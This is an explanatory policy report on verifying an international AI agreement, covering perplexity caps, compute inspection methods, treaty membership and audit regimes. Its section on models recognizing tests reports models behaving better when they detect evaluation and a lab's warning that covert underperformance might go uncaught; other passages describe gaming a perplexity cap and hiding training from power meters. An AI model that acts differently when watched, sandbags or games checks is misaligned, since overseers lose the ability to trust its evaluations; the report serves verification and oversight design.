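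A cap would also change what companies do. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the wait to find better training methods. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would get around a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be even smaller, because the developers of the open models weren't under a cap and had less reason to concentrate on the second stage.

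A company could also cheat with a model that never uses the letter Z, an example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Whenever a Z comes next, $p_i$ is zero and $-\ln p_i$ is infinite, so the average is infinite too. The model would satisfy any cap and could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that, but smaller distortions could be enough. If a company made its model assign a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a symbol that accounts for one token in a thousand, the loss would rise by about 0.046. If OpenAI's figures are in the same units, that is more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Developers have so far wanted low scores and have had little reason to fake a high one, so we can't judge from the measure's good record as a research tool how reliable it would be as a legal limit.

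Larsen and colleagues also worry about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming, such as when a company trains for a different objective or changes how it splits text into tokens. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to elicit abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. They still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

For a treaty, perplexity looks like a useful warning sign but a poor sole limit. If a company had to declare any model that crossed a threshold for compute, perplexity or capability, it would need to game all three measures to avoid declaring a model. Kaplan apparently also wants several measures, including capability after all training and a model's tendency to evade monitoring. The drafters would have to include a way to update the thresholds they choose.

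### When models recognize tests

Capability scores and safety tests have their own problem because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic had investigators use tools for reading the model's internal states to review records of its behavior in automated safety audits, and a judge then scored each record. In 43% of the records, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

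OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more of these signs, according to OpenAI highlights listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The companies' percentages measure different things, so they don't show whose models are worse.

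cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognizing a test changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards, on a task that tempted it to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

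Anthropic's earlier experiments on Mythos Preview had more mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, it cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by Transformer. This is a particular problem for a treaty whose duties depend on a capability score.

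A test provides weaker evidence when a dangerous model can recognize that it is being tested, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.75. If the dangerous model recognizes 43% of tests and passes all of those, its pass rate rises to $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.20$, or about 54%, and a pass multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.7. Failures lose much less of their value as evidence. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 16 without recognition and by about 9 with it.

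A verifying body should act on failed tests, but treat a pass mainly as proof that the company ran the test. It should also ask for evidence from situations that a model is less likely to recognize as a test, such as records of ordinary use. OpenAI tried something similar for GPT-6 Astra by forecasting misbehavior from simulations of its staff's work with the coding agent Codex.

### What inspectors could use now and what needs development

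Baker and colleagues divide the technical job into two parts. Inspectors must check that declared uses of large-scale compute are what the company says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. Their paper and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cover most of the known methods.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
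| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | Inspectors visit data centers, count chips and install cameras | Usable now, if the host allows access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Staff answer questions or report violations | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Search for hidden data centers | Analysts use satellite images, power records and intelligence | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
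| Bandwidth limits | Operators restrict the data links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| On-chip location checks | A chip answers distant servers, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| On-chip activity records | Security features log traces of the work for confidential analysis | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |
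| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Re-running sampled work | Inspectors repeat random pieces of declared work and compare results | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Meters show whether electricity use fits the declared work | Needs development |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run among many sites, so a violator may not need one conspicuous building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 megawatts raises the count to between 10,000 and 30,000. A utility can see a 10-megawatt customer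 but can't tell from the size of the load whether it runs AI, and a 0.1-megawatt site has no distinguishing features visible from outside. The utility must also be willing to share its records, and a government with something to hide could forbid that.

Interviews can start immediately, and a large training run involves many people who could be questioned. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many accomplices a violator needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The tanker experience favors commitments that take many people to break, and a secret training run on thousands of chips would probably need many people.

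Bandwidth limits are the closest equivalent in AI to a separate ballast tank. Serving users requires little data to pass between groups of chips, since a page of text is only a few kilobytes. Training a model across those groups normally means exchanging updates for all of its weights, which for a trillion weights is around two terabytes per exchange without compression. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, which could answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Bandwidth limits would probably be least effective at restricting reinforcement learning, because much of its computation is spent generating text, as it is when serving users.

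A network tap or a re-run could reveal the company's code, data and model, so inspectors need equipment that both sides have vetted and managed-access rules that let a host shield unrelated secrets. Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years, but concluded that most methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more of that research is done.

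During AI training, chips typically compute in step, pause to exchange updates, and compute again, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that serving users doesn't produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a verifier that reads a facility's meter 20 times per second and looks for that rhythm. The method can fail if something between the chips and the meter filters out the rhythm, because the rest of the reading still looks normal. A battery that smooths the site's power use might do this, even by accident. The model also takes many of its values from earlier work, so it still needs a trial in a working data center.

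Sensors closer to the chips would leave fewer places to install a filter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electrical current supplied to Nvidia H200 chips, including periods when training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much hidden computation, of any type, is consistent with a power record. If engineers can predict the electricity needed for declared work only to within 5%, a violator may be able to hide extra work of about that size.

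### The sample agreement

An invented treaty, the sample agreement, puts these lessons together. Its members promise the following:

- They declare every data center that could contribute to a large training run. There are 40 such sites.
- Their companies declare any training run above a compute threshold at least 30 days before it begins.
- Qualified outsiders test the resulting model before release.
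- Companies report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The definitions close some of the gaps described above. The compute total includes reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model the new one builds on, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run. "Release" includes use by the company's own staff outside the team that trains and tests the model. Testers are qualified only if they are independent of the developer. An incident is serious if, for example, a model reaches an outside computer system without permission or someone steals its weights. The 72 hours start when an employee or an automated monitor first records the event, and the company can correct its report later.

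The agreement doesn't cap training or guarantee that any model is safe. A member could keep every promise and still release a dangerous model, though the other members would have been told about the training run and outside testers would have had a chance to find the danger. The agreement would still burden companies somewhat, because they would have to reveal their plans early and wait for testers while competitors outside the agreement did not.

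Suppose the threshold is $10^{27}$ operations, each site has 50,000 chips, and each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. A run at the threshold takes about 278 million chip-hours. The 40 sites together have 17.5 billion chip-hours a year, so the forbidden run would use only 1.6% of their capacity. If the violator used a single site, the run would occupy every chip there for 231 days, which inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. If the violator spread the run evenly across all 40 sites over a year, it would use 1.6% of each site's capacity, which is less than a power meter with a 5% margin of error could detect.

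Re-running samples works better against a run spread in this way. Suppose the violator covers the hidden run with false records, so that a share $f$ of all recorded work is fake. If inspectors re-run $n$ randomly chosen pieces of equal size, their chance of picking at least one fake is

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

With $f$ at 1.6%, nine samples a year give a 13% chance of detection, just above the 12.5% that deterred cheating in the simplest version of the restraint-or-race game. Adding the false alarms considered for that game raises the required chance to 34%, which takes 26 samples. A 95% chance takes 188.

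These encouraging numbers hold only if a re-run always exposes a fake and always matches an honest record. Computations on AI chips don't always repeat exactly. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match, 188 samples a year would produce at least one false alarm in 17% of years, so inspectors should check a mismatch again before anyone makes an accusation. A violator could also record the chips as idle instead of inventing work for them, and inspectors would need power readings to notice. Sampling records from 40 sites also can't reveal a run at a forty-first. To find that, inspectors would depend on chip makers' sales records, intelligence, and people willing to talk about the site.

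## Who must join and when the agreement takes effect

The value of every promise in the sample agreement depends on which countries sign it. A violator has to hide a forty-first site only if the site is in a member state, because a company in a country that never joined can build a data center openly and has no obligations to the inspectors.

The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in July that the United States controls about three quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, whereas one with 150 other members but without these two would cover at most 10%.

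### Does a larger group have to promise less?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had argued that high compliance often reflects shallow promises. In 1998, they claimed that an agreement will tend to end up deeper if it begins with a few committed states and admits others later than if it begins with many members.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same water. The states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, and those that join vote on a single limit for all members. If all eleven join, a majority vote leads to the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five that want the least pollution join, they get the limit that the third state prefers, which is much stricter. The smaller agreement is deeper, but it isn't obviously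 better for the water, because the other six states promise nothing.

Gilligan objects that few treaties set one limit for every member. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both allowed different levels for different members. In his own model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member and offers each just enough to make it sign and comply.

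His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to 2.18, of which the fifth state emits 1.34. If the other four commit to leaving it out, the total is 3.47. The four's combined emissions are then 1.47 instead of 0.84, because the fifth state's cut was part of what made their own deep cuts worthwhile.

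The United States and China could likewise accept different compute limits, and a generous limit for a reluctant state would not force the others to loosen theirs. But some AI rules have to be the same for everyone, because inspectors can't compare members that define "release" differently or accept different testing standards. The trade-off could return for these rules, since one reluctant member could weaken them for all.

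Gilligan's result also depends on the convenient assumption, which he acknowledges, that any invited state's refusal blocks the treaty for that round of talks. Without that rule, the fifth state in his example would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each agreement's design features and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006, adjusting for its subject and how long it had been open for ratification.

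| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Precise targets deterred states from joining, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on the world trade system, also notes that the few tests of this kind have found little support for a trade-off between deeper commitments and wider membership.

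AI negotiators should not rely much on the monitoring result. Bernauer and colleagues concede that monitoring in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal, in which case it would not deter states from joining. Negotiators may also have weakened some texts in advance to attract members, which would hide part of the deterrent effect, and the hardest problems may never have produced a treaty. Most importantly, the study counts every ratification equally. That is reasonable for studying what attracts states in general, but by that measure a treaty that gained forty states without data centers and lost the United States would count as a success.

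The finding on assistance seems more useful, even if the 648% is partly because the treaties that offer developing countries money are the ones meant for them. Many states would have little reason to join an AI agreement without a practical benefit, such as training for regulators or access to test tools.

### Why states stay out

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so each state stays in only as long as membership serves it. He concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource the agreement protects.

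A worked example appears in *The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. If country $i$ cuts $q_i$ and all ten together cut $Q$, its net benefit is

$$10Q - 0.125\,q_i^2 .$$

Each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own. If the ten countries act separately, they cut 40 each and their combined net benefit is 38,000. If they maximized their joint benefit, they would cut 400 each and the total would be 200,000, or 20,000 per country. But a country that stayed out while the other nine cooperated would get 32,600, so the full agreement would not hold.

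The agreement is stable with three members. Each member gets 4,600, and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get only 5,600, so it stays out. The combined benefit is 57,200, which is about 12% of the possible improvement.

The result is less discouraging for AI than for climate, because three members could include nearly all the compute that matters. The United States and China are also large enough that if either left, the other would notice at once and could respond. But in Barrett's model, every country gains from any country's emissions cuts, and the benefits of restraint in AI may not add up that way. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, a coalition of careful countries protects its members only partly, however large it is.

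In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed using tariffs to reduce the incentive to stay out of a climate agreement. Members of his club would keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his simulation of 15 regions, none joined without a tariff, but at a carbon price of $25 per ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation.

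The United States' incentive to join shows why such a small tariff works. Without a tariff, joining a club of the other high-income countries with a $25 carbon price would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out, because it would avoid the tariff and collect it from nonmembers.

The tariff fails when the obligation is too expensive. At $100 per ton, most countries preferred to pay the penalty at all but the highest tariffs tested. Likewise, in the restraint-or-race game, a penalty of just over 1 point makes joining the better choice, but the penalty has to exceed 9 points if a year's lead is worth 12. A club could probably push states into declaring data centers and testing models, but it would have much more trouble pushing one into giving up a lead it considers decisive.

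### Chips, cloud services and markets as the penalty

One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalize outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. In an AI agreement, there are three obvious candidates to replace the tariff.

Access to advanced chips is the strongest incentive to join. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies' governments allowed sales only to members, a mid-sized country that wanted large data centers would have little choice but to join.

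The chip penalty is much weaker against the two leading states, the United States and China. A coalition without the United States would be trying to withhold chips from the country that designs them. China already faces much of this penalty, because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to it since 2022 for its own reasons, and China has started building a domestic industry to avoid the rest. Offering to lift the restrictions would give China a real reason to join, but it would also give more compute to a rival of the United States.

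Cloud access, the right to rent computing power over the internet, has similar limits because the largest providers are American. But a provider can cut off a customer within a day and restore service just as fast, so the penalty can change soon after a state's behavior does. Losing access would matter most to countries that rent their compute, and less to China, which has large providers of its own.

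Denying market access is the only substantial penalty available to states without frontier developers. Members could refuse to let companies sell frontier models on their territory unless the developer's home state had joined. But while a small tariff in Nordhaus's model brings a net gain to the country that imposes it, barring the best models would hurt a country's own businesses and hospitals, which would soon ask for exemptions. People could also download models with public weights even if the law prohibited it. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which would be a risky assumption about the United States or China.

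A softer version looks more workable. Members could admit a foreign model if its developer accepts the agreement's tests, even if the developer's government has not signed. This would cover the models that members' citizens use, but it would not give inspectors access to American or Chinese data centers.

Members can also keep some benefits for themselves. Bernauer and colleagues cite Barrett's later argument that a treaty attracts more states if outsiders can't share in its research. For AI, members might reserve test methods, help with securing model weights, and detailed incident reports. Urgent warnings should go to everyone, since a model that has escaped onto one country's computers can reach another's.

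### An entry-into-force rule based on compute

An entry-into-force rule sets out what must happen before a treaty binds anyone. It protects early signatories from taking on duties that their competitors avoid. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* uses a game-theoretic model to explain why negotiators often agree unanimously on such a rule even when some do not intend to sign. If the United States or China supported such a rule, that would therefore be only weak evidence that it planned to ratify.

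The sample agreement could take effect once its members hold a given share of the world's leading AI compute. With 75% of that compute in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere, the required share determines who can block the agreement.

| Share required | Who can block the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | Neither the United States nor China |
| Above 10% and up to 25% | The United States and China together, but neither alone |
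| Above 25% and up to 85% | The United States |
| Above 85% and up to 90% | The United States or China |
| Above 90% | The United States, China, or others with enough of the remaining 10% |

Without the United States, the largest possible share is 25%, so any higher threshold gives the United States a veto. Without China, the maximum is 85%, so a threshold above 85% gives China a veto too.

The United States and China each have a reason to want the other bound first. The United States could insist on a threshold above 85% so that it never has to restrain itself while China races, but that would give China a veto over the agreement taking effect. China could insist on anything above 25% for the same reason, which would give the United States a veto. Mutual vetoes are probably unavoidable for duties that would make either country give up its lead, but they are much less useful for a duty to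 report incidents.

A low threshold can also make the second-largest state decisive. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries that produced 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. With an AI threshold of 20%, an American refusal would put China in the same position.

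A minimum share alone isn't enough, because the United States could meet any threshold up to 75% by itself. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from parties responsible for at least two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Gilligan notes that when it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals involved.

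The protocol's fixed reference year is worth copying because AI data centers go up quickly, which can shift countries' shares of the world's compute. If an American company moved 5% of the world's compute to the Gulf, the largest share that countries other than the United States could reach together would rise from 25% to 30%. Drafters would also have to decide whether such a site counts toward the country where it stands or the owner's home country. If they want to ensure that both leading states join, naming them in the agreement is simpler.

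### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of requiring too many states to ratify. Under Article XIV, the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as themselves. India objected to the rule and blocked consensus on the text.

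Australia then took the draft straight to the UN General Assembly, as Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts. The Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, but adoption did not bring it into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty cannot take effect without those nine.

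An agreement that every state on a long list must ratify is unlikely to take effect, even when most of those states are willing. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10%. For two states it would be about 90%. Real decisions aren't independent, and some holdouts justify their delay by citing other holdouts, which makes full ratification even less likely.

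The treaty's organization built the monitoring network under provisional arrangements, and the stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But no member can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. An AI body in the same position could perhaps collect incident reports and train staff for decades without being allowed into a data center.

Other treaties started with fewer members and grew:

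- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It took effect in 1970 without China and France, both nuclear powers, which joined in 1992.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention required any 65 states. Once that number was reached the starting date was fixed, and the United States ratified four days before it. American chemical companies had lobbied for ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with nonmembers.
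- The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, had demanding conditions but let each state waive them for itself. Most did. Argentina and Brazil, with the region's most advanced nuclear programs, came fully under it only in 1994.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging case because its low threshold for taking effect put pressure on the holdouts. But that pressure worked on a government that already intended to destroy its chemical weapons. The current US administration rejects global AI governance entirely, and a date for the agreement to take effect is unlikely to change that on its own.

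The sample agreement could take effect in two stages. Site declarations and incident reports would start once 20 states had ratified, which would give inspectors practice. Advance notice of training runs and mandatory testing could slow a country's developers, so these requirements would start only after both the United States and China had ratified. That way, early members would not have to slow down alone. A state could waive this second condition for itself, as Latin American states could waive similar conditions under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region.

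### What a body could verify without either

Suppose the 40 large sites are spread in proportion to compute, with 30 in the United States, 6 in China and 4 elsewhere. A body without the two leading states could visit only the four sites elsewhere. Hidden runs would be easier to detect there, because a run at the threshold would use about 16% of the four sites' capacity, compared with 1.6% of the capacity of all 40, and 16% is well above the 5% error of a power meter. But few developers would hide a run at those four sites when they could train openly at the other 36.

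Such a body could still do some useful work. It could inspect American-owned data centers in member states and track shipments of chips and chip-making machines through their ports. It could test any model that companies sell in those states or publish for download, including many Chinese models. It could also collect incident reports from victims, because a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has its own records.

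It could not establish when a foreign training run began, what a developer's staff did with a model before release, or whether the public version is the most capable one. Its tests would come after release, when the weights of an open model can no longer be recalled. Under the sample agreement, inspectors could therefore check the data center declarations and part of the incident reporting, but very little of the rest.

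### Members without frontier developers

An agreement between only the two leading states would cover most of the compute, but other states have reasons to want to join. An AI agent that escapes can reach computers in any country. According to The Next Web, the UN panel also warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. If only the two leading governments judged whether their own companies were safe, other governments would have little reason to trust the verdict or help enforce it.

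Equal membership does not require equal duties. The sample agreement could have three tiers:

1. States that are home to a frontier developer accept all four duties.
2. States that only host large data centers declare them, admit inspectors and report incidents there.
3. All other states report large imports of AI chips and announce any plan for a large site. In return they receive the body's reports and training, and can send inspectors.

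If the agreement gives some states lighter duties, that treatment should end automatically once they no longer qualify. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets states with very little nuclear material skip most reporting and routine inspections. Saudi Arabia kept such an arrangement for years while it built its first research reactor, and gave it up only in 2024. Under the sample agreement, a state should therefore move to a tier with heavier duties before it receives the chips that would put it there.

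Inspectors from states in the lower tiers may also be the most acceptable. The Lowy Institute's article argues that a country with frontier companies could go easy on them or use an inspection to copy a rival's methods, while Australia has no such companies. It acknowledges that Beijing would not regard a US ally as neutral. Inspectors from Kenya or Singapore might be easier to accept, and a team could mix nationalities. A harder problem is that most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The article recommends that Australia fund a research program and test verification equipment in working data centers. Australia has 160 of these, and 90 more are in development.

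Lower-tier states matter mainly because developers could move their training there. If the United States and China both joined, the four sites elsewhere would still have room for about six threshold-size training runs a year. A developer that disliked the rules could rent that capacity, and a host government might welcome the investment. The UAE, for example, signed the September call and is building very large data centers with American partners.

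The sample agreement already closes part of this gap because its duties apply to both places and companies. A member declares the sites on its territory, whoever owns them, and its companies declare their large training runs, wherever they take place. To escape both duties, a developer would have to move its legal home and its chips to nonmembers. Subsidiaries make moving the legal home easier than it sounds. Moving the chips depends on whether chip makers may still sell to countries outside the agreement. The chip penalty would be effective in this case, though not against the two leading states.

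## Inspecting AI companies directly or auditing their national regulators

The sample agreement binds states, but companies would have to do most of the work of complying with it. If a developer waits five days to report that one of its models has broken into an outside network, its home state has missed the 72-hour deadline, even if no official knew about the incident. The state can keep its promise only if it has a law that makes companies report, an office that receives the reports, and a way to notice missing reports.

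A verifying body can check AI safety commitments in two ways. It can send inspectors to the companies, using access that the state has promised to provide, or it can audit the state's own regulator and leave company inspections to that regulator. Chemical and nuclear treaties use direct inspection, while civil aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies audit governments. The choice depends mainly on whether member states worry about careless companies or about each other.

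### From a treaty to a chemical plant

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, and it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. Suppose a company in Ohio makes 12 metric tons of it a year. The company never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an international inspector has no right of her own to walk through its gate. The convention gets her there in four steps:

1. The treaty obliges each member to give inspectors access to the relevant plants and to pass laws that apply its rules to people and companies.
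2. In the United States, a 1998 act of Congress makes declarations and inspections compulsory for companies. If an owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a search warrant.
3. Each member names a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. In the United States this is the State Department, while the Commerce Department collects the declarations from industry.
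4. The Ohio company makes more than 1 ton a year, so it declares the plant to the Commerce Department, and the government passes the declaration on. Because it also makes more than 10 tons, the OPCW can select the plant for a routine inspection. American officials accompany the inspectors, and the United States answers to the other members if the company turns them away.

National law is the weakest part of this system. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but its chemical plants did not receive their first routine inspections until 2000. Congress barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Dozens of other members still had incomplete laws two decades after the convention took effect.

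An AI treaty could copy the four steps, but the national laws implementing it would have to cover more companies at each site. A chemical company usually owns its plant and knows what the plant makes. In a data center, one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model. The building's owner can let inspectors in but can't explain the training run to them. If the developer and the data center are in different member states, the two national authorities also have to share information, and the treaty should specify which one is responsible for the declaration.

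Direct inspection lets inspectors see the evidence for themselves, so they can catch violations by governments as well as companies. But the body has to hire people who understand how frontier models are trained, and inspections bring them close to secrets that companies and governments want to protect.

### How aviation audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether each government is able to inspect airlines, rather than inspecting them itself. Its auditors look at a state's aviation laws, its regulator's staff and guidance, how the regulator licenses pilots and airlines, and whether it follows up on safety problems. They work through several hundred standard questions, and a state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO publishes the scores. It can also announce a "significant safety concern" when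 a state seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly.

Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can ground foreign airlines and crews, although ICAO itself cannot. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator does not. China accepts foreign crew licenses only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the European Union has a similar rule.

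After Thailand did poorly in an ICAO audit in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published a safety concern in June, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator, which had to recertify the country's international airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. States that use audits in this way evidently decide for themselves when a problem is over.

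ICAO also helps states that fail its audits because they lack expertise. Trager and colleagues mention the Kyrgyz Republic, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff on site after a 2016 audit. Many AI regulators would need similar help.

However, a regulator can score well in an audit and still regulate poorly. The United States scores well above the world average, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate testing to the companies they oversee, because qualified testers are scarce elsewhere. An auditor who counted statutes and staff could easily give high marks to a regulator that did this.

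### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations on laws and institutions, which about 200 countries and territories have committed to follow. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other governments or international organizations grade both how well a country's laws match the recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as effective supervision of banks.

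FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list. Such a country has committed to fix its problems by agreed deadlines and accepts closer monitoring until it does, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. It currently contains Iran and North Korea, against which FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it asks only for extra checks on transactions (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). On October 30, FATF took Bulgaria, Monaco, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo off the grey list. It also warned Vietnam, which stays on the list, about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

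Grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transactions. The usual explanation for its influence, from *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019), is that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk and move money away, which makes it expensive for a government to do nothing. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

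Estimates of how much gray-listing reduces capital inflows vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list. The problems that get a country listed may also drive investors away, so they used an algorithm to search 2,842 candidate variables for those that predicted either capital inflows or listing, and controlled for them. Inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. When they counted only the quarter of the announcement and the quarters just before and after it, the drop was 4.8%.

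Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a quarter, that means $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less coming in, compared with $7.6 billion less under the IMF paper's main estimate. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation.

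Other researchers doubt that the market mechanism works at all. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) describes its results as confirming earlier findings that question it. Banks consult many other lists and can buy risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from a label for a whole country. The list could still change policy if finance ministers believed that being listed would hurt. The IMF estimate also rests on few cases, since grey-listing accounts for only about 0.7% of its observations. Listing probably costs some countries a noticeable amount of money, but the estimate of 7.6% of GDP is too weak to plan around.

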